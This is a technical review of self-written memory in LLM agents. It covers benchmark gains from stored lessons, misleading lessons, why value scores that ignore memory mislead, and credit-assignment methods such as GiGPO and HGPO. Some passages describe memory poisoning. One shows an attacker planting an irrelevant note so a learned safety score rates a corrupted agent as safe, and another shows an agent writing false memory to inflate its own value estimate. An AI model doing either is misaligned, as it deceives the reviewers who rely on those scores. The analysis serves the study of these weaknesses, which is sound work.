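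On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the lessons raised the success rate from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7 to 53.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7 to 46.3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, Flash gained 4.6 points and Pro gained 3.4. Lessons from failures also helped. On the shopping tasks, they raised Flash's success rate to 49.7 per cent, from 46.5 with lessons from successes alone.

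The agents achieved this with a judge whose labels on the shopping tasks were right only 72.7 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges of different quality by flipping correct labels at random, and success rates were similar for judges between 70 and 90 per cent accurate. They conclude that the method is robust to grading errors. But random flips are independent of the agent's mistakes, so they are the least harmful kind of error under the Error-Independence Assumption. A judge that gets 20 per cent of labels wrong because of one repeated misunderstanding could do more damage than random flips at the same rate.

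Asadolahi and colleagues see no conflict with their own results. They think self-graded memory helps when work that looks right usually is right, and becomes risky when it often isn't.

A more direct challenge to the gains is that writing and retrieving lessons takes tokens an agent could use on the task itself. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent without memory up to 15 steps per task, against 10 for agents with memory, to bring their token use closer together. Each agent ran three times on four WebArena sites. The agent without memory beat ReasoningBank by 44.8 to 39.3 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash, 32.7 to 24.6 with GPT-5.4-mini and 42.1 to 37.0 with Qwen 3.6-27B. On a set of office tasks, the two tied at 55.6 per cent.

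The agent without memory had more steps and a tidier version of each web page to read, so these results don't show that the lessons were harmful. They suggest a newer model may gain more from extra time on the task than from lessons it wrote itself. Hajimiri and colleagues also suspect that weaker models write poor lessons and then have trouble ignoring them, which would fit the large gap for GPT-5.4-mini.

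### Lessons drawn from one outcome

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a task even when the outcome is graded correctly. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) gives the example of an exhaustive search that used up an agent's budget and caused it to fail, yet was stored in memory as a successful way to search.

*Hippo* (2026) describes a bad lesson that caused failures in later tasks. An agent had to list the code repositories with more than 100 stars that a user had contributed to, and the correct answer was that there were none. The program that wrote lessons had access to that answer, and its lesson was to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson in three related tasks and answered "N/A" in all of them, although each had repositories to report. It failed all eight attempts at each task. A later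 version saved a procedure for finding and sorting the repositories, and all 24 attempts succeeded. That version both hid the answer from the lesson-writing program and left out lucky successes, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Luck can make lessons misleading even when the grader is correct, because a good decision sometimes turns out badly. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks, each offering two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed which was more reliable. A model read about one run in which the better tool had failed by chance, then followed ReasoningBank's instructions to write a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

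Across 11 models, sessions given the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent for those given an irrelevant note instead. Part of this may be reasonable caution, since a tool that has just failed might be broken. When the log included a statement that failures were independent, which made such caution unnecessary, the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 without the statement. Six models showed a clear effect, while for the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the study ruled out an effect of 10 points or more.

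Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no comparable effect, so the models in these sessions were more easily persuaded to abandon a good choice than to make a bad one. This is consistent with the Echo Gap, because the models could check every lesson against a reliable log, which a self-grading agent doesn't have.

The wording of the instructions caused some of the harm. ReasoningBank uses one instruction after successes and another after failures, and the failure instruction calls for recovery procedures even if the agent did nothing wrong. When Nakayashiki used a single instruction for both outcomes and let the model write that nothing needed to change, the rate of worse choices fell from 11.6 to 3.1 per cent.

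## Why a score that ignores or absorbs memory can fail

A stored score rates one finished task, while a value estimate predicts how well an agent will do from its present position. Developers can use these predictions in training, or to decide which tasks an agent may do without review. The prediction depends on how they describe the agent's position. If the description leaves out memory, two agents with very different prospects can look the same. If it includes the whole memory store, almost every position is new, so past runs provide little evidence for the prediction.

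### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ and receiving reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For the invoice agent, the state might be the ledger, the purchase orders and the invoice on the screen. The agent can post the invoice, hold it or ask the clerk, and a correct payment might earn a reward of 1.

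This rule mentions only the current state and action, which is enough if the process has the Markov property:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots) = \Pr(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Earlier history, in other words, doesn't change the odds of the next state and reward.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition of a policy's value in a state:

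$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s]$$

This value function is the average total of future rewards for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three correct payments in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

In many tasks, the agent can't see the whole state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small game where a player has to reach a cookie. A force turns 90 per cent of upward moves into downward ones until the player presses a button that switches it off. The screen looks the same whether the force is on or off, so the player has to remember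 whether they have pressed the button, which takes only one bit of memory.

An agent's notes can be hidden from a scorer in the same way. Neither the ledger nor the invoice shows whether the notes are sound or corrupted.

### Which scores need the Markov property

A test of the finished result doesn't need the agent's memory. If the right amount has gone to the right account, the payment is correct whatever the agent remembered. A grade for a whole run doesn't need it either, because the grader judges what has already happened and doesn't have to predict anything.

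Forecasts can also do without memory if they come from complete runs. The Monte Carlo method estimates the value of a position by letting the agent finish many runs from there and averaging the total rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that these averages converge to the correct value even when part of the state is hidden, although they vary a lot between samples. That value is an average over the hidden states, so it may be wrong for any one of them.

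Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the run to finish. After each step, it moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

This usually varies less than a Monte Carlo estimate, but it assumes that the next state is worth the same however the agent reached it. That assumption holds if the state has the Markov property. Otherwise, one run can get credit for rewards that only a different run could earn.

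Toro Icarte and colleagues demonstrate the error with a game whose screen never changes. The player takes three actions and gets a reward of 1 only for playing 1, 2 and 3 in that order, so the reward for the last action depends on the history. The player can store one past action, which is enough to play perfectly by choosing 1 when the memory is empty, 2 when it holds a 1, and 3 when it holds a 2.

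Suppose the player starts with 2 and stores it. The run has already failed, but its memory looks exactly like that of a perfect run just before the last action. One-step TD learning therefore values the bad opening at $\gamma$, or 0.9 with the discount factor used above. The correct opening is two steps from the reward, so its value is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81. The bad opening looks better, although its true value is zero. In the experiment, a learning algorithm that used such estimates never stopped switching between perfect play and play that earned nothing.

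Monte Carlo estimates avoid this error because every run that starts with 2 ends without a reward. Using the rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate also helps. In the cookie game, a method that used 20 steps did far better than the same method with 5. Training methods that judge a single step by comparing value estimates before and after it can make the same error.

### When the score leaves memory out

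Suppose a score reads only the invoice screen, and the same invoice can reach agents with different notes. An agent with sound notes handles it correctly with probability 0.9, while an agent with corrupted notes does so with probability 0.2. If 80 per cent of past runs had sound notes, the estimate will be:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

The estimated 0.76 chance of success is 0.14 too low for agents with sound notes and 0.56 too high for the others. More data wouldn't correct this, because the estimate would only settle more firmly on 0.76. Checking forecasts against results wouldn't expose the problem either, because about 76 of every 100 invoices would be correct, which matches the score.

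A manager can use the estimate of 0.76 to predict how many of next month's invoices will need correcting, provided the mix of notes stays the same. But the estimate is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular agent should post an invoice without review. If the firm skips review when the estimated chance of success is at least 70 per cent, agents with corrupted notes will qualify.

The manager's forecast also fails if the share of agents with sound notes changes. The success rate is 0.55 if only half of them have sound notes, and 0.34 if a fifth do. Poisoning or drift could cause such a fall without any change to the model, the invoices or the screen. Repairing the notes would make the old estimate too low.

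Vereecken and colleagues describe the general problem as a loss of the Markov property under state abstraction, which means treating several distinct states as one. In their example, action $a$ in the first state leads to state 2a and action $b$ leads to state 2b, but the abstraction merges 2a and 2b. When the agent then takes action $a$ in the merged state, the outcome depends on its previous action. If that was $a$, the agent moves to state 3 with an expected reward of 0, and if it was $b$, the agent moves to state 4 with an expected reward of 1. The merged state alone is therefore not enough to predict the next state or the expected reward.

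You can build a new MDP from the merged states by giving each original state a weight, such as the 0.8 and 0.2 in the invoice example, and averaging. Vereecken and colleagues note that many choices of weight are valid and that the resulting MDP only approximates the original. The invoice screen doesn't determine which weights are right today.

Acting on a score can also change its weights. Toro Icarte and colleagues write the value of taking action $a$ after observation $o$ as:

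$$q_\pi(o, a) = \sum_s P_\pi(s \mid o)\, q_\pi(s, a)$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that the hidden state is $s$, and it depends on the policy $\pi$. A firm that sees the value 0.76 might tell its agent to stop asking the clerk about freight. If the clerk's answers had been keeping the notes accurate, the share of sound notes could fall from 80 to 50 per cent, and the chance of success on this invoice would drop to 0.55. In an ordinary MDP, moving a policy towards the actions with the highest values makes it at least as good as before. With hidden states, this guarantee covers only small changes, because a large one can change the hidden-state probabilities used to compute those values.

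### Adding memory to the state

The obvious repair is to let the score read the memory as well. *Memento* treats its case-retrieving agent as a memory-augmented MDP, and Wang (2025), in *Memento 2*, develops the theory. The augmented state is the environment's state together with the agent's memory:

$$x_t = (s_t, M_t)$$

In each step, the agent uses $s_t$ and $M_t$ to retrieve a case $c_t$, and the LLM chooses an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the system updates the memory. Everything this process uses was in $x_t$ or arose during the step, so earlier history adds nothing:

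$$\Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_t, c_0, \dots, c_t) = \Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, c_t)$$

Wang treats the choice of case as the agent's action and the fixed LLM as part of the environment. This makes the augmented process an ordinary MDP with its own value function. The invoice has a value of 0.9 with sound notes and 0.2 with corrupted ones, and these values stay the same however often the notes are corrupted.

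Wang writes that the process is no longer strictly Markov in $s$ once memory is involved, but memory doesn't change what an action does to the environment. If two agents post the same invoice, their ledgers change in the same way whatever their notes contain. The notes affect which action an agent chooses, now and later. The ledger and the invoice can therefore be enough to predict the effect of a given payment, but not how well an agent will do.

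Adding memory to the state is a much older idea than LLM agents. Toro Icarte and colleagues trace the use of external memory in partially observable problems to Littman's work in 1993. *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning in a Simple POMDP* (Geiger, Eloy and Wyart, 2021) defines a state as everything about the world at a given time, including the agent's memory.

The augmented-state result also follows almost directly from the definitions. In Wang's basic model, the agent records every situation, action, reward and next situation in memory. If nothing is ever deleted, $M_t$ contains the agent's whole history, and any state that includes the whole history has the Markov property because it leaves out no earlier information. The result shows that a suitable state exists, but not that it is small enough to learn from.

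### What the augmented state has to include

The result requires that $M$ contain everything the agent keeps that can affect its later behaviour, and that the update depend only on the current augmented state, the action, the new outcome and chance.

The first condition covers more than the text of the notes. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025), which treats memory management as a series of decisions, lists metadata, usage statistics and system constraints among the things a state may have to include. It leaves the exact contents to the designer, whose modelling choice determines which parts of history can affect a decision.

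A score computed only from the text of an agent's stored procedures can't predict behavior that depends on a failure count. The agent described in *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) stops retrieving a procedure after three failed episodes in a row, until another component revises it. Two copies of this agent may hold identical procedures, while one has just failed twice with a procedure and the other has just succeeded with it. If both fail with it next time, the first loses access to the procedure and the second keeps it.

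*Memento-Skills* (2026) applies Wang's result to an agent that rewrites its own library of skills, and argues that the process stays Markov as the library changes. Its algorithm keeps general tips, skills and a table of each skill's success rate separately. When the agent blames a skill for a failure, it creates a new skill if the old one has had enough uses and its success rate is below a threshold. Otherwise it edits the old one. The augmented state must therefore include the counts of uses and successes as well as the tips and skills. The success rate alone isn't enough, because the next result will change it more for a skill that has worked once in two attempts than for one that has worked 50 times in 100.

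A score based only on the retrieved excerpt also breaks the first condition. In Wang's model, the LLM acts only on the excerpt and the current situation, so these may be enough to predict the agent's next action, but not what it will do on later tasks, when the search will return other entries. Suppose two agents retrieve the same sound note for today's invoice, but one has a corrupted note about the supplier whose invoice comes next. With the earlier success rates and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two invoices together are worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.71 to the first agent and 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.08 to the second. A score based on today's excerpt must give both agents the same value.

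Some agents also keep part of the record of their current task outside the model's context. *LoongReflect* (2026) describes a search agent that stores its work as a tree. The model sees the task, the branch it is working on and a compressed memory, while the software keeps the full tree and the archived branches for later diagnosis and recovery. Two searches can therefore look the same in the context window but have different stored work available for recovery.

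The second condition can fail when someone else writes to the memory. Wang's update uses only the agent's own step, but a workplace assistant may share its store with a whole chat channel, and a maintenance program may merge notes overnight. If colleagues add notes at random, with chances that depend only on the current augmented state, the additions are another source of randomness and the Markov property still holds. It fails if the writer responds to something outside the state. For example, if an attacker plants a second note because the first one failed last week, predicting the agent's next memory would require knowing what the attacker remembers. A program that rebuilds notes from old logs causes the same problem unless the state includes the logs.

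The environment state $s$, the other half of the augmented state, can also be incomplete. Wang assumes $s$ is the true state of the environment, but a real agent usually sees only part of it. In the three-action game, the player's observation and memory together still lack the Markov property, because neither records the number of actions taken or whether the first one was correct. An invoice system would have a similar gap if a firm allowed only three freight exceptions per supplier each quarter. The fourth exception would break the rule even if the agent's screen looked the same as it did for the first. The state would need to include the number of exceptions so far, whether or not the agent had noted it.

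### The price of including everything

Suppose the memory store contains 20 facts, each of which may be true or false. They have $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, so adding them to the state multiplies the number of states by that figure. An agent that handled 100 invoices a day would take almost 29 years to process one invoice for each combination, even if all the invoices were identical.

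Real notes have far more possible wordings than this, although most combinations never occur. An agent's store also tends to change slowly, so the agent may handle two invoices on the same day with nearly the same store. But if the agent adds a record after every task and never deletes one, no augmented state occurs twice. A method that keeps a separate average for each state would then base each estimate on at most one run.

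Wang's convergence results need further conditions to deal with this. The first result keeps the memory fixed while the agent learns which cases to retrieve. The second lets memory change, but much more slowly than the value estimates, and requires the memory to stay bounded and its contents to settle. *Memento-Skills* adds a tip and revises its skills after each failure, then tries the same task again, so it isn't clear that the second result applies to it. Wang also acknowledges that larger memories may cause computational problems.

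A separate result shows that the agent approaches the best possible policy as the cases in its memory cover the range of situations more densely and retrieval errors disappear. Unless the number of distinct situations is limited, this requires the memory to grow without end, which conflicts with the condition that it stay bounded.

The result also assumes that the LLM will act almost optimally whenever it retrieves a case from a sufficiently similar situation. Similarity depends only on the situation, not on what the agent did or whether the record is accurate. If the invoice agent stores a 400-euro overpayment as a success, that case is a perfect match for the next invoice of the same kind. Under Wang's assumption, the agent reads it and still makes the right payment. The theory therefore doesn't cover poisoned entries or overrated mistakes, and developers can't use it to predict how a value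 estimate will behave when memory contains them.

Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee can be weak. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, across all situations, between the agent's action probabilities and the optimal ones. For rewards between −1 and 1, Wang's limit on the lost value is:

$$\frac{2\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is $200\Delta$. The best and worst possible values are only 20 apart, so the limit is informative only if $\Delta$ is below 0.1 everywhere, and one badly covered situation is enough to violate that condition.

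A value estimate for an LLM agent would usually come from a neural network that reads text and generalises from similar examples, so the same state doesn't have to recur exactly. But the network has to learn which parts of the memory matter, and with few examples it may learn to rely on the wrong ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs on the same invoice, 80 have sound freight notes in memory and 20 have corrupted ones. A note that the supplier prefers email happens to appear in 72 of the sound memory stores and 2 of the corrupted ones, but it doesn't affect how the agent handles the invoice. At the earlier success rates, runs with the email note succeed about 88 per cent of the time, and runs without it about 42 per cent. A learned score that relied on this pattern would rise from 0.42 to 0.88 if someone added the email note to a corrupted store, although the agent's real chance of success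 would stay at 0.2. An attacker who knew the pattern could add the note to make a poisoned agent look safe.

With enough varied data, a network could learn that only the freight note matters. But 20 entries contain many accidental patterns it could learn instead, and a store with hundreds of entries contains many more.

An agent can also raise such an estimate by writing something false to its memory. In the cookie game, positions where the force is off have a high value because the player can go straight to the cookie. A player with one freely writable bit of memory can record that the force is off before pressing the button. It then appears to be in one of these valuable positions, although nothing in the game has improved. Toro Icarte and colleagues identify this as a source of unstable learning, and neither of the two learning methods they tried in this game could use the bit to solve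 it consistently. Both did better with a memory that could store only observations the player had actually made, which rules out recording events that never happened but can still leave out something important.

### Belief states and sufficient statistics

A score doesn't have to choose between the screen alone and the whole memory store. It can use a short summary, as long as the summary keeps every distinction that affects the forecast. A summary $z_t$ of the history $h_t$ is a *sufficient statistic* for predicting an outcome $y$ if:

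$$\Pr(y \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(y \mid z_t, a_t)$$

In words, someone who has the summary gains nothing from reading the history as well.

The standard example in a POMDP is the belief state, which gives a probability for each possible hidden state. After action $a$ and a new observation $o'$, the new belief in state $s'$ is:

$$b'(s') \propto \Pr(o' \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of reaching $s'$ before accounting for the new observation. Multiplying by $\Pr(o' \mid s')$ gives more weight to states in which that observation is likely, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

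For the invoice agent, the hidden state could be whether its notes are sound. The scorer starts with a belief of 0.8 that they are. If the agent gets an invoice wrong and its notes don't change, the belief becomes:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

After the agent gets the first invoice wrong, the forecast for the next similar invoice drops from 0.76 to 0.43. After a second mistake, it falls to 0.24, close to the true rate for corrupted notes. If the agent gets the first invoice right instead, the forecast rises to 0.86. Past results improve the forecast, which confirms that the screen alone lacks the Markov property. However, the scorer needs to carry forward only one number.

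This scorer never reads the notes, so an irrelevant edit about email can't affect it. But it can detect corruption only from its effects, so a poisoned agent might send one large payment to the wrong account before the belief changes at all. The update will also assign evidence to the wrong cause if the notes fail in a way that the scorer's list of hidden states leaves out.

A sufficient statistic can be much smaller than the history it replaces. Geiger and colleagues study a game with two slot machines, each of which pays either +1 or −1. The player doesn't know which machine wins more often. A record of the last $m$ choices and results has $4^m$ possible versions, so ten plays give 1,048,576, the same number as the 20 yes-or-no facts. But the two win rates add up to 100 per cent, such as 60 and 40, so a win on the first machine is as much evidence for it as a loss on the second. If the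 player starts with no preference, the belief after ten plays depends only on how many results favour each machine, so there are only 11 possible beliefs.

Players can do well with even less memory. Geiger and colleagues analyse a strategy that keeps a confidence level for the current machine, raises it after a win, lowers it after a loss, and switches machine after a loss at the lowest level. With eight levels and win rates of 60 and 40 per cent, their formula implies that the player chooses the worse machine about 0.2 per cent of the time in a very long game. But such a strategy is hard to find. When Geiger and colleagues trained players from random starting points and let them use the memory freely, the results were very poor.

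A belief state can also be large. A belief over a million possible memory contents needs a probability for each of them, and Geiger and colleagues warn that this can make problems hard to solve in terms of beliefs. The invoice example is easy because it reduces the whole store to one question, whether the notes are sound.

Whether a memory is sufficient also depends on what it is used for. Du describes agent memory as serving as a belief state, and argues that it should be a sufficient statistic for choosing good actions. The three-action game shows why this may not be enough for a score. The player needed to remember only one action to play perfectly, but a score based on that same memory rated a hopeless position as highly as a winning one. A firm can't assume that notes which keep an agent working well are also enough for a scorer to predict how well the agent will do.

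LLM agents usually summarise in ordinary language, which Du calls a messier counterpart of the belief update. When a summary changes the finance manager's "probably freight" to "freight", a belief of perhaps 0.7 becomes 1. Under the update rule, no later evidence can lower a probability of 1 unless that evidence is impossible under the belief. The agent would treat each new discrepancy as another freight charge.

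A score can miss a violation when the agent's summary has lost the relevant instruction. In an example from Du, the instruction is never to call the production database directly. If the summary omits it, the summary may be identical to one from an agent that never received the instruction. The same database call is a violation for the first agent but acceptable for the second, and no score based only on the summary and the call can distinguish the two cases.

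## How differing memories bias credit for single steps

Developers often train an agent by having it attempt the same task several times and then making the choices from its better runs more likely. This works if those choices caused the better results. But when two runs reach the same screen with different memories, one may already be more likely to succeed, and the next action can then get credit or blame for a difference that the memory caused.

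### Learning from groups of runs

An *advantage* measures how much better an action turned out than the training method expected. Some methods train a second neural network to supply the expectation. Group-based reinforcement learning saves that cost by using the average result of several runs at the same task. In GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, a run with reward $R_i$ in a group of $N$ runs has the advantage:

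$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

If four of eight runs succeed and get a reward of 1, and the other four fail and get 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each success then has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. Training makes everything the model did in the successful runs more likely and everything it did in the failed ones less likely.

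Judging every step by the run's final result is too crude for long tasks. A run in the household benchmark ALFWorld can take 50 steps, and the reward comes only at the end. If the agent opens six wrong cupboards before it finds the apple and the run succeeds, all six count as good moves, while one fatal mistake near the end makes dozens of sound steps count as bad.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes GiGPO, a method for giving credit to single steps. Runs at the same task often pass through the same environment state, such as one page of search results. GiGPO collects the actions that agents took in that state, computes the discounted reward that followed each, and applies the formula above to those returns to get a step advantage. It then adds the step advantage to the advantage of the whole run.

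Their example comes from the shopping benchmark WebShop. In one run, the agent opens the second item on a results page, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another, it goes from the same results page to the next page and fails. Opening the first item gets the most credit, opening the second gets less because the reward came later, and moving to the next page gets the least.

GiGPO needs no extra runs, because more than 65 per cent of the states in ALFWorld recurred during training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, it succeeded on 86.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 65.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8 and 56.8 per cent for GRPO.

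### Six runs at one screen

GiGPO treats all runs at the same screen as comparable. Suppose six runs of the invoice agent reach the same invoice. Three have the supplier's correct bank account in their notes, and the other three have an old one. The agent can open the purchase order first (action x) or the contract first (action y), and which one it opens first has no effect on the payment.

| Notes | Action | Reward | Advantage at this screen |
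|---|---|---|---|
| Good | x | 1 | +1 |
| Good | x | 1 | +1 |
| Good | y | 1 | +1 |
| Bad | y | 0 | −1 |
| Bad | y | 0 | −1 |
| Bad | x | 0 | −1 |

The average advantage is +0.33 for x and −0.33 for y. Yet x and y did equally well in runs with good notes and equally badly in runs with bad notes. x looks better only because two of the three agents that chose it had good notes. Without discounting, the whole-run advantages are the same as those in the table, so the gap between x and y would be twice as large in GiGPO's total.

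This false credit does less harm than the averages suggest, provided the model can read the notes. Suppose it chooses x two-thirds of the time when the notes are good. Under the usual training rule, a run that takes x with an advantage of +1 raises the model's score for x in proportion to 1/3, and a run that takes y with the same advantage lowers it in proportion to 2/3, so two runs with x and one with y cancel exactly. A single group may by chance have too many of one action, but the errors roughly average out over many groups.

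So for GiGPO the mixed memories mainly add noise, which can still slow training when a group has only eight runs. The cancellation fails if a method first averages the results for each action and then gives every run that took x the same +0.33 and every run that took y the same −0.33. With good notes, the push towards x is then:

$$2 \times 0.33 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.33 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.44$$

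The push is just as large with bad notes, so the model learns a preference for x that has no basis.

### Comparing runs with the same recent history

He, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem "context inconsistency" in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*. They compared the advantages from GRPO and GiGPO with those from "Oracle" groups, in which all steps share the current state and the same recent history. Both methods' advantages differed noticeably from the Oracle advantages, GRPO's more than GiGPO's. Oracle groups are small, so part of the difference is probably noise in the Oracle advantages.

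Training on Oracle steps alone failed. Their method, HGPO, instead places each step in several nested groups. Level 0 contains all steps at the same current state, as in GiGPO. Level 1 keeps only those whose previous state also matches, level 2 requires two matching earlier states, and so on up to level $K$:

$$G_0 \supseteq G_1 \supseteq \dots \supseteq G_K$$

HGPO calculates an advantage $A_k$ at each level and takes a weighted average:

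$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k A_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} (j+1)^\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to levels with longer shared histories. With $\alpha = 0$, all levels count equally. The default is $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose the six invoice agents opened their notes one step before they reached the invoice, so their previous screens differ. With $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. At level 1, runs with good notes are compared only with one another and all have the same reward, so their advantages are zero. The same holds for the runs with bad notes. The average false advantage of x falls to:

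$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.33 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 \approx 0.11$$

That reduction depends on how the software weights groups with zero advantage. He and colleagues write that their experiments omit these groups from the weighting. If the software then rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, level 0 gets all the weight and the false advantage stays at 0.33. The better-matched comparison showed that the action made no difference, but the calculation would treat that result as missing.

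Stricter matching also costs data. Let $b_k$ be the bias of the advantage at level $k$, meaning its average error, and $v_k$ its variance, meaning how much it fluctuates by chance. HGPO's theory assumes that bias is lowest at the deepest level and variance is highest there. For the weighted average, it gives:

$$\text{Bias} = \sum_k w_k b_k, \qquad \text{Variance} = \sum_k w_k^2 v_k$$

With weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and variances of, say, 0.2 and 0.5, the average has a variance of 0.24. However, the second formula holds only if the errors at different levels are uncorrelated, which is unlikely because the groups are nested and each step's own return enters at every level. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the variance would be 0.38. That is still below 0.5, so averaging helps, but less than the formula implies.

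The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed after training with each method. "History" is the number of recent steps the model could read, and "unfamiliar" tasks differ from those in training.

| Model and history | ALFWorld, familiar: GiGPO | HGPO | ALFWorld, unfamiliar: GiGPO | HGPO | WebShop: GiGPO | HGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2 steps | 90.2 | 92.8 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
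| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 steps | 93.3 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2 steps | 93.3 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 steps | 95.6 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 77.8 | 79.3 |

HGPO helped the smaller model most. He and colleagues suggest that this model takes longer, more repetitive routes, which give its histories more chances to differ. But in all three columns, the smaller model trained with GiGPO gained more from having four steps of history instead of two than from switching to HGPO.

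The comparison with GiGPO also mixes two changes, because HGPO adds nested groups and leaves out the whole-run advantage. A version of HGPO that used only level 0 isolates the effect of the nested groups. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, removing the deeper levels lowered the smaller model's success by 5.0 points with two steps of history and 3.3 with four. On WebShop, the result fell by 3.4 points with four steps but rose by 1.7 with two. HGPO's own WebShop result with two steps varied by about 4 points between tests, so the evidence for the nested groups is clearer on ALFWorld.

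Long shared histories are also rare. With four steps of history, agents could compare only 19 per cent of ALFWorld steps and 9 per cent of WebShop steps at the deepest level. Fan and Liu (2026) found in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that 44.5 per cent of steps in ALFWorld and 33.7 per cent in WebShop got no credit from comparisons that required matching histories.

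The ProGPO method fills the gaps by estimating how promising each state is and giving a step credit for moving to a better one. Its success rate was 90.1 per cent on ALFWorld and 71.5 per cent on WebShop, compared with 87.8 and 67.6 per cent for the best competing method. Its formula for comparing actions spreads the weights only over levels where returns differ, so the formula alone would leave the false advantage in the six-run example at 0.33.

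### A separate record of progress

*BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gets more comparisons by matching what the agent has achieved instead of the exact screens it has seen. Software keeps a record of the whole run so far, including which objects the agent has found and which operations it has completed. It uses this record only to assign credit, and the model never reads it.

Hand-written rules turn the record into a general stage of progress and each command into a general function. For example, in an ALFWorld task that requires putting two objects in one place, taking an object from elsewhere counts as acquiring it, while taking one back out of the destination counts as undoing a placement. The two commands look much the same and can be told apart only from the history.

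BLPO can then pool results from different tasks. Before pooling, it subtracts the average return at each concrete screen, so that easy tasks don't make every action in them look good. It also gives less weight to comparisons that rest on few screens and to older results, which lose half their weight after eight training updates.

With the 1.5B model and two steps of history, BLPO reached 94.0 per cent on familiar ALFWorld tasks, 91.5 on unfamiliar ones and 74.0 on WebShop. All three results are higher than HGPO's with the same history, but lower than HGPO's published results with four steps.

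The record seems to be useful because it is shared across tasks. When BLPO could use its record only within each task, success on familiar ALFWorld tasks fell to 87.6 per cent, below the 92.3 per cent it reached without any progress credit. In late training, the record supplied credit for 52 per cent of ALFWorld steps and 22 per cent of WebShop steps where a comparison at the same screen supplied none.

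But BLPO also compares actions taken at the same screen, ignoring earlier history. This comparison averages the returns for each action and gives every run that took the action the same credit, so in the six-run example it would consistently favour x by about 0.30. If the progress record distinguished good notes from bad ones, the comparison based on that record would correctly find no difference between x and y. BLPO treats such a tie as an inactive comparison and gives the same-screen credit full weight. Exact ties should be rare when many tasks contribute to the record, but the example shows that a good record doesn't automatically correct the same-screen comparison.

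The quality of the record is also limited by its rules. Under one WebShop rule, a product is worth opening if its title contains at least two-thirds of the words in the request and its price is acceptable. A firm would need to write comparable rules for invoices, including one that checks whether the agent's notes hold the right account.

### Merging runs that meet at a screen

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, merge all the runs in a group into one map. For each screen $s$, the map records how often agents took each action, $\mu(a \mid s)$, and how often each next screen followed, $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Success has a value of 1 and failure 0. The values of all other screens come from solving these equations together:

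$$Q(s,a) = \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Here $\beta$ is a discount factor, set to 0.98. A screen's value can depend on runs that never visited it, if they passed through a later screen on the same route. An action's credit is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, divided by the spread of the action values at that screen. The method adds this credit to the whole-run advantage, giving the credit five times the weight.

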